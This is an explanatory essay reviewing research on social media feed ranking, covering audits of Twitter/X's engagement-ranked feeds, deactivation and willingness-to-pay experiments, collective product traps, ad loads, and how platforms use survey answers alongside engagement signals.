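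*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of this kind. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten posts that the ranked feed had ready for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. Some took part more than once, so the audit covers 1,730 pairs of feeds.

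For each post, participants judged which emotions the author was expressing and reported how the post made them feel. For political posts, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other political side. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like this one, choosing yes, no or indifferent.

### Angrier posts, and politics that users wanted less

The supplement to Milli, Carroll and colleagues' 2023 version of the paper gives the results as percentages as well as in standard deviations (SD):

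| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts expressing any anger | 18% | 26% | +0.47 SD |
| Posts hostile to the other political side | 9% | 12% | +0.24 SD |
| Posts that users wanted | 63% | 65% | +0.06 SD |
| Political posts that users wanted | 60% | 56% | −0.18 SD |
| Political posts that users did not want | 16% | 22% | (same measure) |

The SD measures how much participants' average scores for their chronological feeds varied. For anger, +0.47 SD is a rise of 0.19 points on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). That is large compared with the differences between users' feeds, but most posts in both feeds expressed no anger.

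Out of every 100 political posts, Twitter's ranked feed had four fewer that users wanted and six more that they didn't want than the chronological feed, which didn't try to predict what anyone would like. Users still wanted more than half of the political posts in the ranked feed. Across all posts, the ranked feed scored slightly higher than the chronological one. Both feeds contained about the same amount of politics, so the algorithm must have chosen better posts on other subjects.

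Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, since platforms test whether their algorithms keep users coming back. Users did report slightly more happiness (+0.12 SD), but also more anger (+0.27 SD), sadness and anxiety.

A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, so it isn't a neutral baseline. Posts from the news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological sets and 14 times in the ranked ones. Some of the extra anger in the ranked sets may therefore come from replacing news headlines with people's opinions.

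The ranked feed also contained 1,387 posts by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, compared with 151 in the chronological feed. No other account gained more than 144. The news site Platformer reported that month that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's posts, which Musk denied. If the report was right, the ranked feed included some posts for reasons other than predicted engagement.

The participants were paid online workers who used the Chrome browser. They were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). The audit covered just over two weeks, and the platform has changed a great deal since.

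In a later study, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tracked 243 users of X in late 2023 and switched each of them between the two feeds for a week at a time. The ranked feed contained less news, but the news came from sources that were less extreme and less in line with the user's own politics. This doesn't directly contradict the audit, because Wang and colleagues rated the news sources while Milli and colleagues asked about the posts themselves, and an angry post can link to a moderate newspaper.

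An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds, avoids the problem of possible interference by the platform's owner. According to Northwestern University (2026), researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed was chronological and another maximised predicted engagement. The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content. This result makes it less likely that the audit's main finding was specific to Twitter in one month.

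### More time on the site

In Twitter's own A/B tests, the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform than the chronological one. A company using time spent as its overall evaluation criterion would therefore keep the ranked feed. But the audit suggests that users rated the ranked feed's posts only slightly higher overall than the chronological feed's, and rated its political posts lower.

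Few Twitter users switched off the ranked feed. In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) studied this setting and three others, and found that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of each. This is weak evidence that users approved of the ranked feed, because it was the default.

The same paper shows why companies can't simply compare people who keep a feature with people who turn it off. For the ranked feed, that comparison gave the opposite result to the randomised test. A likely reason is that heavy users are more inclined to change their settings, just as heavy users of Office 365 saw more crashes. A later survey of X users did find that those on the chronological feed used the site somewhat more often.

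When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), which used this group, points out that such an experiment can't give an unbiased estimate of the average effect of personalised ranking, because the two groups influence each other.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a third feed. They scored each post a participant had rated, about 18 once duplicates were removed, as +1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". The ten highest-scoring posts made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. In another version, hostile posts were ranked below any posts they tied with. The table gives the effects in standard deviations (SD), compared with the chronological feed.

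| | Twitter's ranking | Ranking by answers | Ranking by answers, hostile posts lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Ranking posts by users' answers produced a much calmer feed than Twitter's, though slightly angrier than the chronological feed. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. A Democrat would have seen fewer attacks on Democrats and about as many attacks on Republicans. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly from their feelings under Twitter's ranking.

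The version that penalised hostile posts avoided this problem, and users wanted its posts just as much. This was possible because participants said yes to almost two-thirds of all posts, or about 11 out of 18. A typical user had therefore approved more posts than the feed had room for, and the tie-breaking rule determined which of them were left out.

A platform might not get the same results. It chooses from a far larger pool of posts, and the ranking algorithm had already picked about half of the posts in this study. Civil posts from the other side may have been rare in the sample but easy to find on the platform. Participants also never used these feeds. The researchers calculated the effects from answers people had already given, so the test doesn't show whether anyone would have come back the next day.

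### Did users choose this by whom they follow?

Users' choice of whom to follow can't fully explain the angry politics in the ranked feed, because the chronological feed came from the same list of accounts and was less angry. The audit is also evidence against the idea that users prefer the angriest posts from those accounts and the algorithm finds them, because users wanted the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones.

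However, the ranked feed also showed more posts by accounts that participants didn't follow. Accounts they followed wrote 57% of its posts, compared with 69% in the chronological feed, which includes reposts. The unwanted political posts might have come mainly from accounts that users hadn't chosen to follow.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues removed this complication by looking only at posts from accounts that people followed. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and dependability. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, and the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked "For You" feed.

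They then compared each person's ranking of the values with the values in the posts, using a rank correlation, which is +1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For all posts by followed accounts, the average correlation was +0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For the values that the algorithm promoted, it was −0.15. The algorithm promoted posts about obeying rules, tradition and the security of society more than their share of all posts would predict, and posts about caring and dependability less.

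So even among posts from accounts users had chosen, the algorithm tended to promote values those users ranked lower. The correlation is weak, though, and is an average. A post's values are also an imperfect guide to whether someone wants to read it. A person who cares little about tradition may still want to know what a politician said about it.

On average, both Democratic and Republican participants overestimated how closely the values X promoted matched their own.

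### Replies and the partisan gap

The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second, preregistered study, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The gap between the parties therefore seems reliable, but it is unclear whether the feed conflicts with Republicans' values. Republicans may rank tradition and security higher than Democrats do, which could explain part of the gap.

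Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies also play a part. They recorded what participants did on X for 24 hours and compared the posts people engaged with to their values:

| Rank correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Likes | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | +0.06 |

People liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies showed no such pattern, probably because people also reply in order to argue. Only 6.8% of the recorded engagements were replies, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a user's next 100 engagements were 93 likes and 7 replies, then at the highest weight the likes would be worth 93 points and the replies 189. The algorithm would learn mostly from the arguments and show the user more posts to argue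 with, much as Facebook's formula rewarded long comments.

The evidence for this loop is thin. The engagement data with value labels cover 961 actions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, there would be only about 65. The study also didn't change anyone's feed, so it can't establish cause and effect, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. A Stanford University summary, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, goes further than the data and says people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the study suggest the opposite.

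Better support for the explanation came from X. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said that X had changed the formula the month before to give predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and that the change had cut ragebait roughly tenfold. If so, much of the unwanted anger came from one weight that the company could change. But Bier gave no data and didn't define ragebait, and the results from 2023 and 2024 are for a formula that X says it no longer uses.

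### Does the feed change what people think?

In the audit, 34% of the political posts in the chronological feed made readers feel worse about the other side, compared with 38% in the ranked feed. Readers reported these reactions to single posts right after reading them. Testing whether such reactions add up to a change in attitudes requires a longer experiment.

The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram suggested that they don't, even when researchers replaced users' ranked feeds with chronological ones.

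Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, they randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Nearly 5,000 people finished the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

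Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political views. Neither change measurably affected which party people supported, how they felt about the two parties, or how satisfied they were with their lives.

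The accounts people followed help explain the difference. At the end, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed, so their chronological feeds still contained posts from accounts the algorithm may have introduced them to.

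This explanation is plausible but not certain. The people who started on the chronological feed had mostly chosen it, so they may have reacted differently. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't change the results, but it can't rule out differences in personality. The effect of switching the algorithm on is also estimated from only about 1,200 people, and the plausible range for the overall shift in views is 0.04 to 0.21 SD.

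Other differences in design matter too. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party are long-standing attitudes, so a few weeks of different posts may not move them. Views on a recent news story are easier to shift, and the new X experiment measured both kinds of attitude. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also had different algorithms and owners.

A more targeted change to the feed did affect how people felt about the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), by Piccardi and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's ranked feed. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including the amount of news and entertainment, and some of those changes may cancel out. Moving only the hostile posts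 isolates the effect of the content that researchers suspect. Moving them down didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts, so the calmer feed might have passed an A/B test that used those metrics as guardrails.

Feeds can also change what people believe about each other. In the Bluesky experiment, users of the engagement feed overestimated how much partisans dislike each other, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*. Someone could make that mistake without becoming more hostile, so a survey of their own political attitudes would not detect it.

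The finding about followed accounts also affects how to read the 2023 audit. Milli and colleagues used the chronological feed to represent what people had chosen, but by then Twitter had been ranking posts for seven years. If the ranked feed had led participants to follow angrier accounts, their chronological feeds were angrier too, and the difference between the two feeds understates the algorithm's influence.

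## If people keep using a product, does that show they value it?

Experiments can lead to very different conclusions from usage data about whether people value a product. Opening Facebook every day looks like good evidence that someone values it, because they could have done something else each time and can't have forgotten about it, as people forget subscriptions. But people also reveal preferences when experiments let them name a price for giving up an app, pay for a tool that locks them out of it, or offer money for both them and everyone around them to lose access.

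### The price of giving it up

Facebook is free to use, so economists measure its value to users by finding the smallest payment they would accept to give it up, usually for a month. Each participant names a price, and a computer then draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the participant is paid the amount offered and has to quit for that period. Otherwise nothing changes. Participants do best to name their true price, because someone who would need $50 but asks for $80 could miss a $60 offer they would have liked, and if they ask for $20 they could have to quit for $30.

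Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, used this kind of method with 19,923 American users of four platforms. On average, users asked for $101 to give up Facebook for a month, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. They estimate that each platform is worth between $53 billion and $215 billion a year to its American users. Heavier users asked for more money, so time spent is some evidence of value.

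These are large sums for free products, but they measure the value of the whole service, while an A/B test measures the effect of a change to it. A user might want $100 to give up Facebook for a month and still gain nothing from the extra ten minutes a day that autoplay adds.

### What happens when people quit

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news but were less politically polarised, and their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. After the four weeks, they used Facebook much less than the control group did and put a lower price on it.

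The lower price suggests that people had overestimated what Facebook was worth to them, perhaps because they didn't know how easily they would fill the time. But if using Facebook is a habit, a month away may have made people want it less. In that case neither price was a mistake, because people valued Facebook more while they had the habit.

An improvement of 0.09 SD would move someone in the middle of a ranking of 100 people up about four places. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate in *Digital addiction* that an effect of this size is 25–40% as large as that of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy.

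Later experiments found smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) compared people who quit for the six weeks before the 2020 election with people who quit for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. The comparison misses any lasting benefit of the first week, because both groups quit for that week. An exploratory analysis suggests that the Facebook effect came from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25.

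Meta also ran a deactivation study, which became public in November 2025 through a lawsuit by American school districts. The Jakarta Post (2025) reports that Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a project code-named Mercury. According to internal documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Morris writes in *Allegations against Meta* that the project was also meant to cover polarisation, news habits and daily social life. The school districts allege that Meta called off further work instead of publishing the result.

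Meta says the study's method was flawed. At the time, the company internally blamed the "existing media narrative" about itself for the results, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The concern is that people who have often read that Facebook is bad for them will expect to feel better without it and then report that they do.

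This is a serious objection, and it applies to every deactivation experiment, because participants know they have quit Facebook. Their expectations could produce gains as small as these. But expectations less easily explain why people in the 2018 experiment still used Facebook less when they were free to return. Meta's study also lasted only a week, and the public knows of it through one side's court filings. It adds little to the larger experiments, except as evidence of what the company knew.

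In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2026) doubts that social media does much harm, arguing that time spent on it predicts almost nothing about young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school. That is compatible with the experiments on adults, because an average effect of 0.05 SD would be very hard to detect among everything else that affects people's moods. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Deactivation Experiment*, a page from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), describes plans for a global experiment, following pilots with 894 people in three countries.

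Even if quitting Facebook makes people slightly happier, they aren't necessarily wrong to demand $100 to quit. They may use it to follow the news or keep up with relatives, and may think this is worth being slightly less happy.

### Paying to be locked out

The payment people would want for quitting a service doesn't show whether they use it more than they would like. To test this, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set a daily time limit for each of these, starting the next day. When they reached a limit, it closed the service or browser. Some of the group could override the limit at once, some only after a wait of up to 20 minutes, and others not at all.

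Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group set one. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone who always followed their plans would have no reason to pay for it. People want a limit because they expect that in the evening they will watch short clips instead of doing the lesson they had planned.

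The economists also paid another group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. This reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Social media use therefore seems to be habit-forming, so a lapse of self-control also increases later use.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to both results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. But the figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%. In a survey before the experiment, about 42% didn't want to change how long they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

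The estimated loss from overuse is $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $6.60 a month. That is much less than people ask to be paid to give up a single platform. Both figures can be right, because a service can be very useful for an hour a day and a mild waste of time for another 48 minutes. A usage log records both kinds of time in the same way.

The 31% estimate depends on the model, and the sample wasn't representative, although weighting it to match the American population made the estimate larger. The researchers also guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideals. Allcott and colleagues think fewer people would have cut their use without this help, and note that most platforms already offer limits that few people use. The experiment took place before short videos became as common as they are now.

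Spending less time on social media did not clearly make people happier. The paid group's well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, but mainly because they could concentrate better and were less distracted. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant in either group.

### Using something you wish did not exist

People with perfect self-control can also end up using a product they would rather abolish. Suppose a student's friends plan their evenings on an app. The student finds it tedious, and even allowing for the fun parts, using it is like losing $5 a month. Staying off it while everyone else is on it would be worse, because the student would miss invitations, which is like losing $20. If the app didn't exist, the friends would text each other and nobody would lose anything. Then:

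price to quit alone = −$5 − (−$20) = $15

value of the app's existence = −$5 − $0 = −$5

The student uses the app every day and would want $15 to quit alone, but would pay up to $5 a month for the app to disappear for everyone. If all the student's friends feel the same way, each would be worse off leaving alone, so they would all stay, and the company would see excellent retention.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a situation can develop. The first people to join an app usually enjoy it for its own sake. As more people join, being left out becomes more unpleasant, until even people who dislike the app are better off using it.

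Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among American college students in the summer of 2023. They first asked TikTok or Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the platform. They then asked how much it would take if the other participating students at the same university had also received an offer to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether the students would pay, or would need to be paid, to have all participants deactivate, including themselves.

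| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average price to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average price to quit when others are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay something for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The drop from the first row to the second could mean that an app is less fun with fewer friends on it, but that doesn't explain why people would pay to remove the app. An app with nobody on it is worth nothing to its users, but they have no reason to pay to remove it, because they can ignore it for free. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

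Students might also have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of other people staring at their phones. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, which people can go without and not be left out socially. Users put a clearly positive value on everyone keeping their map apps.

The result is better established for TikTok than for Instagram, where fewer than half of users would pay anything and the sample had only 235 users. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who refused probably like the apps more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed to join.

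The collective choice was also less realistic than the individual one. The researchers would carry out a mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants thought there was about a 45% chance of this happening for Instagram. Some may have answered carelessly because of this, but those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more.

People's stated preferences didn't closely match what they would pay for. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60% would pay for everyone at their university to take a month off it. For Instagram, more users said they would prefer a world without it (57%) than would pay for the month off (46%). The questions differ, since a month's break is a much smaller change than a world without the app, but the gaps are a reason not to rely on any one percentage.

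An A/B test would not reveal this kind of trap, because a user's friends stay on the platform whichever version the user gets. It may even reward a company for making the trap worse. Suppose version B messages people who have been away for a day to say that their friends have posted 12 photos. More of them may come back because the message makes staying away less pleasant, even if the photos are no more enjoyable than before. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to make life worse for people who don't use their products.

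### What people put up with

Since 2013 Facebook has shown no ads to a random 0.5% of its users, without telling them, as a comparison group for its A/B tests. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, describes a 2022 survey of 53,166 users in 13 countries, carried out with researchers from Meta. People who had not seen an ad for up to nine years wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, and people who saw ads wanted $31.04, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on the site.

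In a more recent experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026, *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*) gave 1,810 American Facebook users a browser extension. For one group, it hid 82% of the ads, which had made up about an eighth of the feed. Over six weeks, this raised time on the platform by only 6% and didn't detectably change the payment people asked for to quit Facebook.

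One reading is that people barely mind ads. They can scroll past an ad in a second, and some ads are useful. The unchanged prices in both experiments support this reading.

The other reading is that time spent barely measures what bothers people. Someone who finds every eighth item irritating may keep scrolling because the other seven include news from their sister. Irritation shows up in the log only if it is strong enough to end a visit. The amount people would want to be paid to quit Facebook isn't much more sensitive, because it reflects the value of everything on Facebook at once. Collis and colleagues could reliably detect only a difference of $3.18 a month or more, about a tenth of what Facebook was worth to users. If ads caused each person $2 worth of annoyance a month, the survey would probably have missed it. The extension in the 2026 experiment worked only in desktop browsers,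 so it didn't affect ads in the phone app.

In a second treatment in the 2026 experiment, the extension replaced another group's targeted ads with ads that Facebook had chosen for other people. In the long run these users spent 13% less time on Facebook, but their price for quitting, measured after six weeks, was no lower. Perhaps the worse ads ended visits that users didn't value much, or perhaps the price was measured too imprecisely to detect a real loss. A company that judged the change by time spent would conclude that users had lost a great deal, even though their price for quitting gave no sign of it.

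How a company interprets continued use matters when it wants to show more ads. The results from the nine-year group imply that 10% more ads would reduce time spent by about 0.9%. Such a change could easily pass a guardrail on time spent, whether users were indifferent to the extra ads or disliked them but stayed. Offering an ad-free version for a fee would test more directly whether users dislike the ads, although people who dislike ads may dislike paying even more. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' simulations, about 17% of users would choose the paid version.

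## Are surveys and user controls a better guide than behaviour?

Clicks and time spent can miss regret and irritation, so many platforms also ask users what they think of what they see. Survey answers and settings such as "show me less of this" are stated preferences. But people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and people don't always choose what they say they want.

### From a few answers to a ranking

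Milli and colleagues could re-rank posts by users' actual answers because participants had rated every post. A platform can't ask every user about every item, so it asks a few users about a few items and trains a model to predict the other answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses survey answers to rank Reels, its short videos. Randomly chosen viewers see one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers reduce each answer to a yes or a no, then train a small model to predict it from the main ranking system's existing predictions about the viewer's behaviour. The new prediction becomes one more term in the ranking formula.

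Suppose a simple version of the formula is

score = E + w × S

where E is a post's predicted engagement, S is the probability that the user would call it worth their time, and w is the weight on the survey prediction.

| | E | S | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel about parking | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| Guide to fixing a tap | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.54 |

The quarrel ranks first when only engagement counts, and the guide ranks first when w is 0.5. The order changes at w = 0.24. The company can't work out from the survey which weight to use. If it picks whichever weight gives the best retention in A/B tests, users' survey answers count only as far as they help retention.

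Predictions of users' survey answers are also rough. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with 18 people from platforms, universities and a research institute. Five of the seven platforms represented already used surveys about individual items. One said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' real answers, which means they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Such predictions are often wrong about a particular person and post, but small improvements can add up over hundreds of posts.

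Meta previously used a simple rule to guess viewers' interests from their behaviour. When the rule predicted that a video matched someone's interests, it was right 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the new model. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings mostly confirm that the model does what the engineers trained it to do. The rise in engagement shows that a platform can rank by survey answers without reducing engagement.

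### Who answers

*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) estimates how much satisfaction differs between customers who answer a survey and those who don't. It covers 8,880 customer-service sessions, only 6% of which have a survey response. A model estimated every customer's satisfaction from the transcripts. The average was 3.62 for customers who answered and 2.91 for those who didn't. If these estimates are right, a company that relied on the survey would report 3.62 when the true average was about 2.95.

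Feedback can also be biased towards users with strong reactions. According to *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025), pleased and annoyed users both click on a feedback button more often than indifferent ones.

Platforms reduce the problem by choosing whom to ask at random and by giving more weight to groups that rarely answer. Suppose half of a platform's users are heavy users, 80% of whom like the feed, and half are light users, 50% of whom do, so 65% of all users like it. If heavy users are four times as likely to answer, the raw survey result is 74%. Counting each light user's answer four times brings it back to 65%. But this works only if the light users who answer resemble those who don't. If the discontented ones ignore the survey, the weighting gives more influence to light users who are unusually content, and the result is too high.

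An A/B test doesn't remove this bias if one version creates more of it. If version B annoys some people so much that they leave before the question appears, B's score goes up.

### What the question asks

Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that "Does this post make you angry?" gets significantly different answers from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" They also had trouble getting answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, since being "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

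In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions on a large social media platform, using between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each. The first asked whether a video matched the viewer's interests, the second whether it was worth their time, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers to the third question correlated at about 0.6 with answers to the other two, so the questions overlapped but weren't interchangeable. The third question was the best predictor of whether people came back the next day. Adding it to the ranking improved retention and engagement in a 14-day A/B test.

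A survey question that predicts return visits is useful to the company, but it isn't necessarily the best measure of what users want. Someone may correctly expect to come back and watch more videos, even though they wish they could stop. If a company chooses a survey question because it predicts return visits well, the survey loses some of its value as a check on return visits.

A platform can also justify a controversial decision to show some content less by trying different survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question that supports the decision, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

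### Stars, thumbs and what people watch

Netflix members used to rate films from one to five stars, and the company used the ratings to predict what else they would rate highly. In 2012 the Netflix engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico warned that ranking by predicted ratings alone could leave out films that members would want to watch but might not rate highly. Suppose someone gives a documentary about a famine five stars and a silly comedy three, then watches another comedy after work. Both ratings can be honest, because the person was judging the films, not choosing what to watch that evening. But they may also have given the documentary an extra star because it is the sort of film they wish they watched more often.

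In 2017 Netflix replaced its star ratings with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which later became a common way to rate chatbots' answers. With thumbs, viewers can say they liked a comedy without grading it against a documentary. But thumbs also lose information, because a lifetime favourite and a pleasant hour's viewing both get a thumbs-up.

In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (2018), Zhao, Harper and colleagues tested what happens when a site switches from predicting ratings to predicting actions. They randomly assigned 1,508 users of the film website MovieLens to six recommendation systems and followed each person for a month. One system predicted star ratings. Another predicted positive actions, which meant clicking for details, adding a film to a wishlist or rating it at least four stars. A third combined the two.

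| | Ratings | Actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 | 14.1 |
| Further pages browsed per user | 41.8 | 72.6 | 48.4 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

Predicting actions doubled the rate of positive actions but more than doubled the rate of negative ones (clicks on "not interested" and ratings of 3.5 stars or less). It also led people to browse many more pages. Across the experiment, users who browsed more tended to be less satisfied, perhaps because they were still looking for something to watch. The combined system kept most of the extra front-page activity, and its users didn't browse significantly more than those using the ratings system.

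The experiment doesn't cleanly separate what people say from what they do, because it counted high ratings as actions. It also doesn't show which system people liked best. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the systems, but only about 60 people per system answered each survey question, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

### Choosing news for someone else

People may say in a survey that they want serious news because it sounds better than admitting they enjoy gossip. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this bias by asking young Americans to choose news for somebody else.

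Participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Half of the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy pages and fiercely partisan sites. Participants then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but had engaged about equally with posts of both kinds.

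Kim and colleagues counted a gap if someone engaged with a low-quality post but gave that kind of content no more than one coin. By this measure, 34 of the 38 eligible people had a gap. But an equal split gives each post 1.25 coins, so a person who gave a post one coin may not have wanted to avoid such posts.

Twenty people with a gap then did an hour-long interview. Each picked one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built that person a feed from 15 posts, explaining each decision aloud. The feeds they built favoured trustworthy sources and resembled an engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. They also contained about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, which is some evidence against the fear that people would use such control to shut out opposing views.

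Choosing for someone else removes the need to defend one's own habits, but it introduces a different bias. Participants may have chosen what they thought a young voter ought to read, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may think differently about their own feeds. Most participants found the feeds they had built more satisfying than the engagement ranking, but they had just spent time building them and wouldn't have to read them.

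Four participants ended up with feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, by thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted educational and trustworthy posts but didn't know which sources were reliable. If people like them told a platform that a false story was accurate, a ranking based on their answers would promote it, even though they wanted the truth.

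### Effects on retention

The workshop supported the usual business case for ranking by engagement. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2020 election experiments, in which replacing the ranked feed with a mostly chronological one cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. But participants thought platforms could raise retention further by adding other signals. Several said at least one of their survey-based predictions correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. In one test, Facebook dropped some measures of quality from the ranking for a random group of users, mainly those that detected clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. This group was more active than other users after a month but less active after two years.

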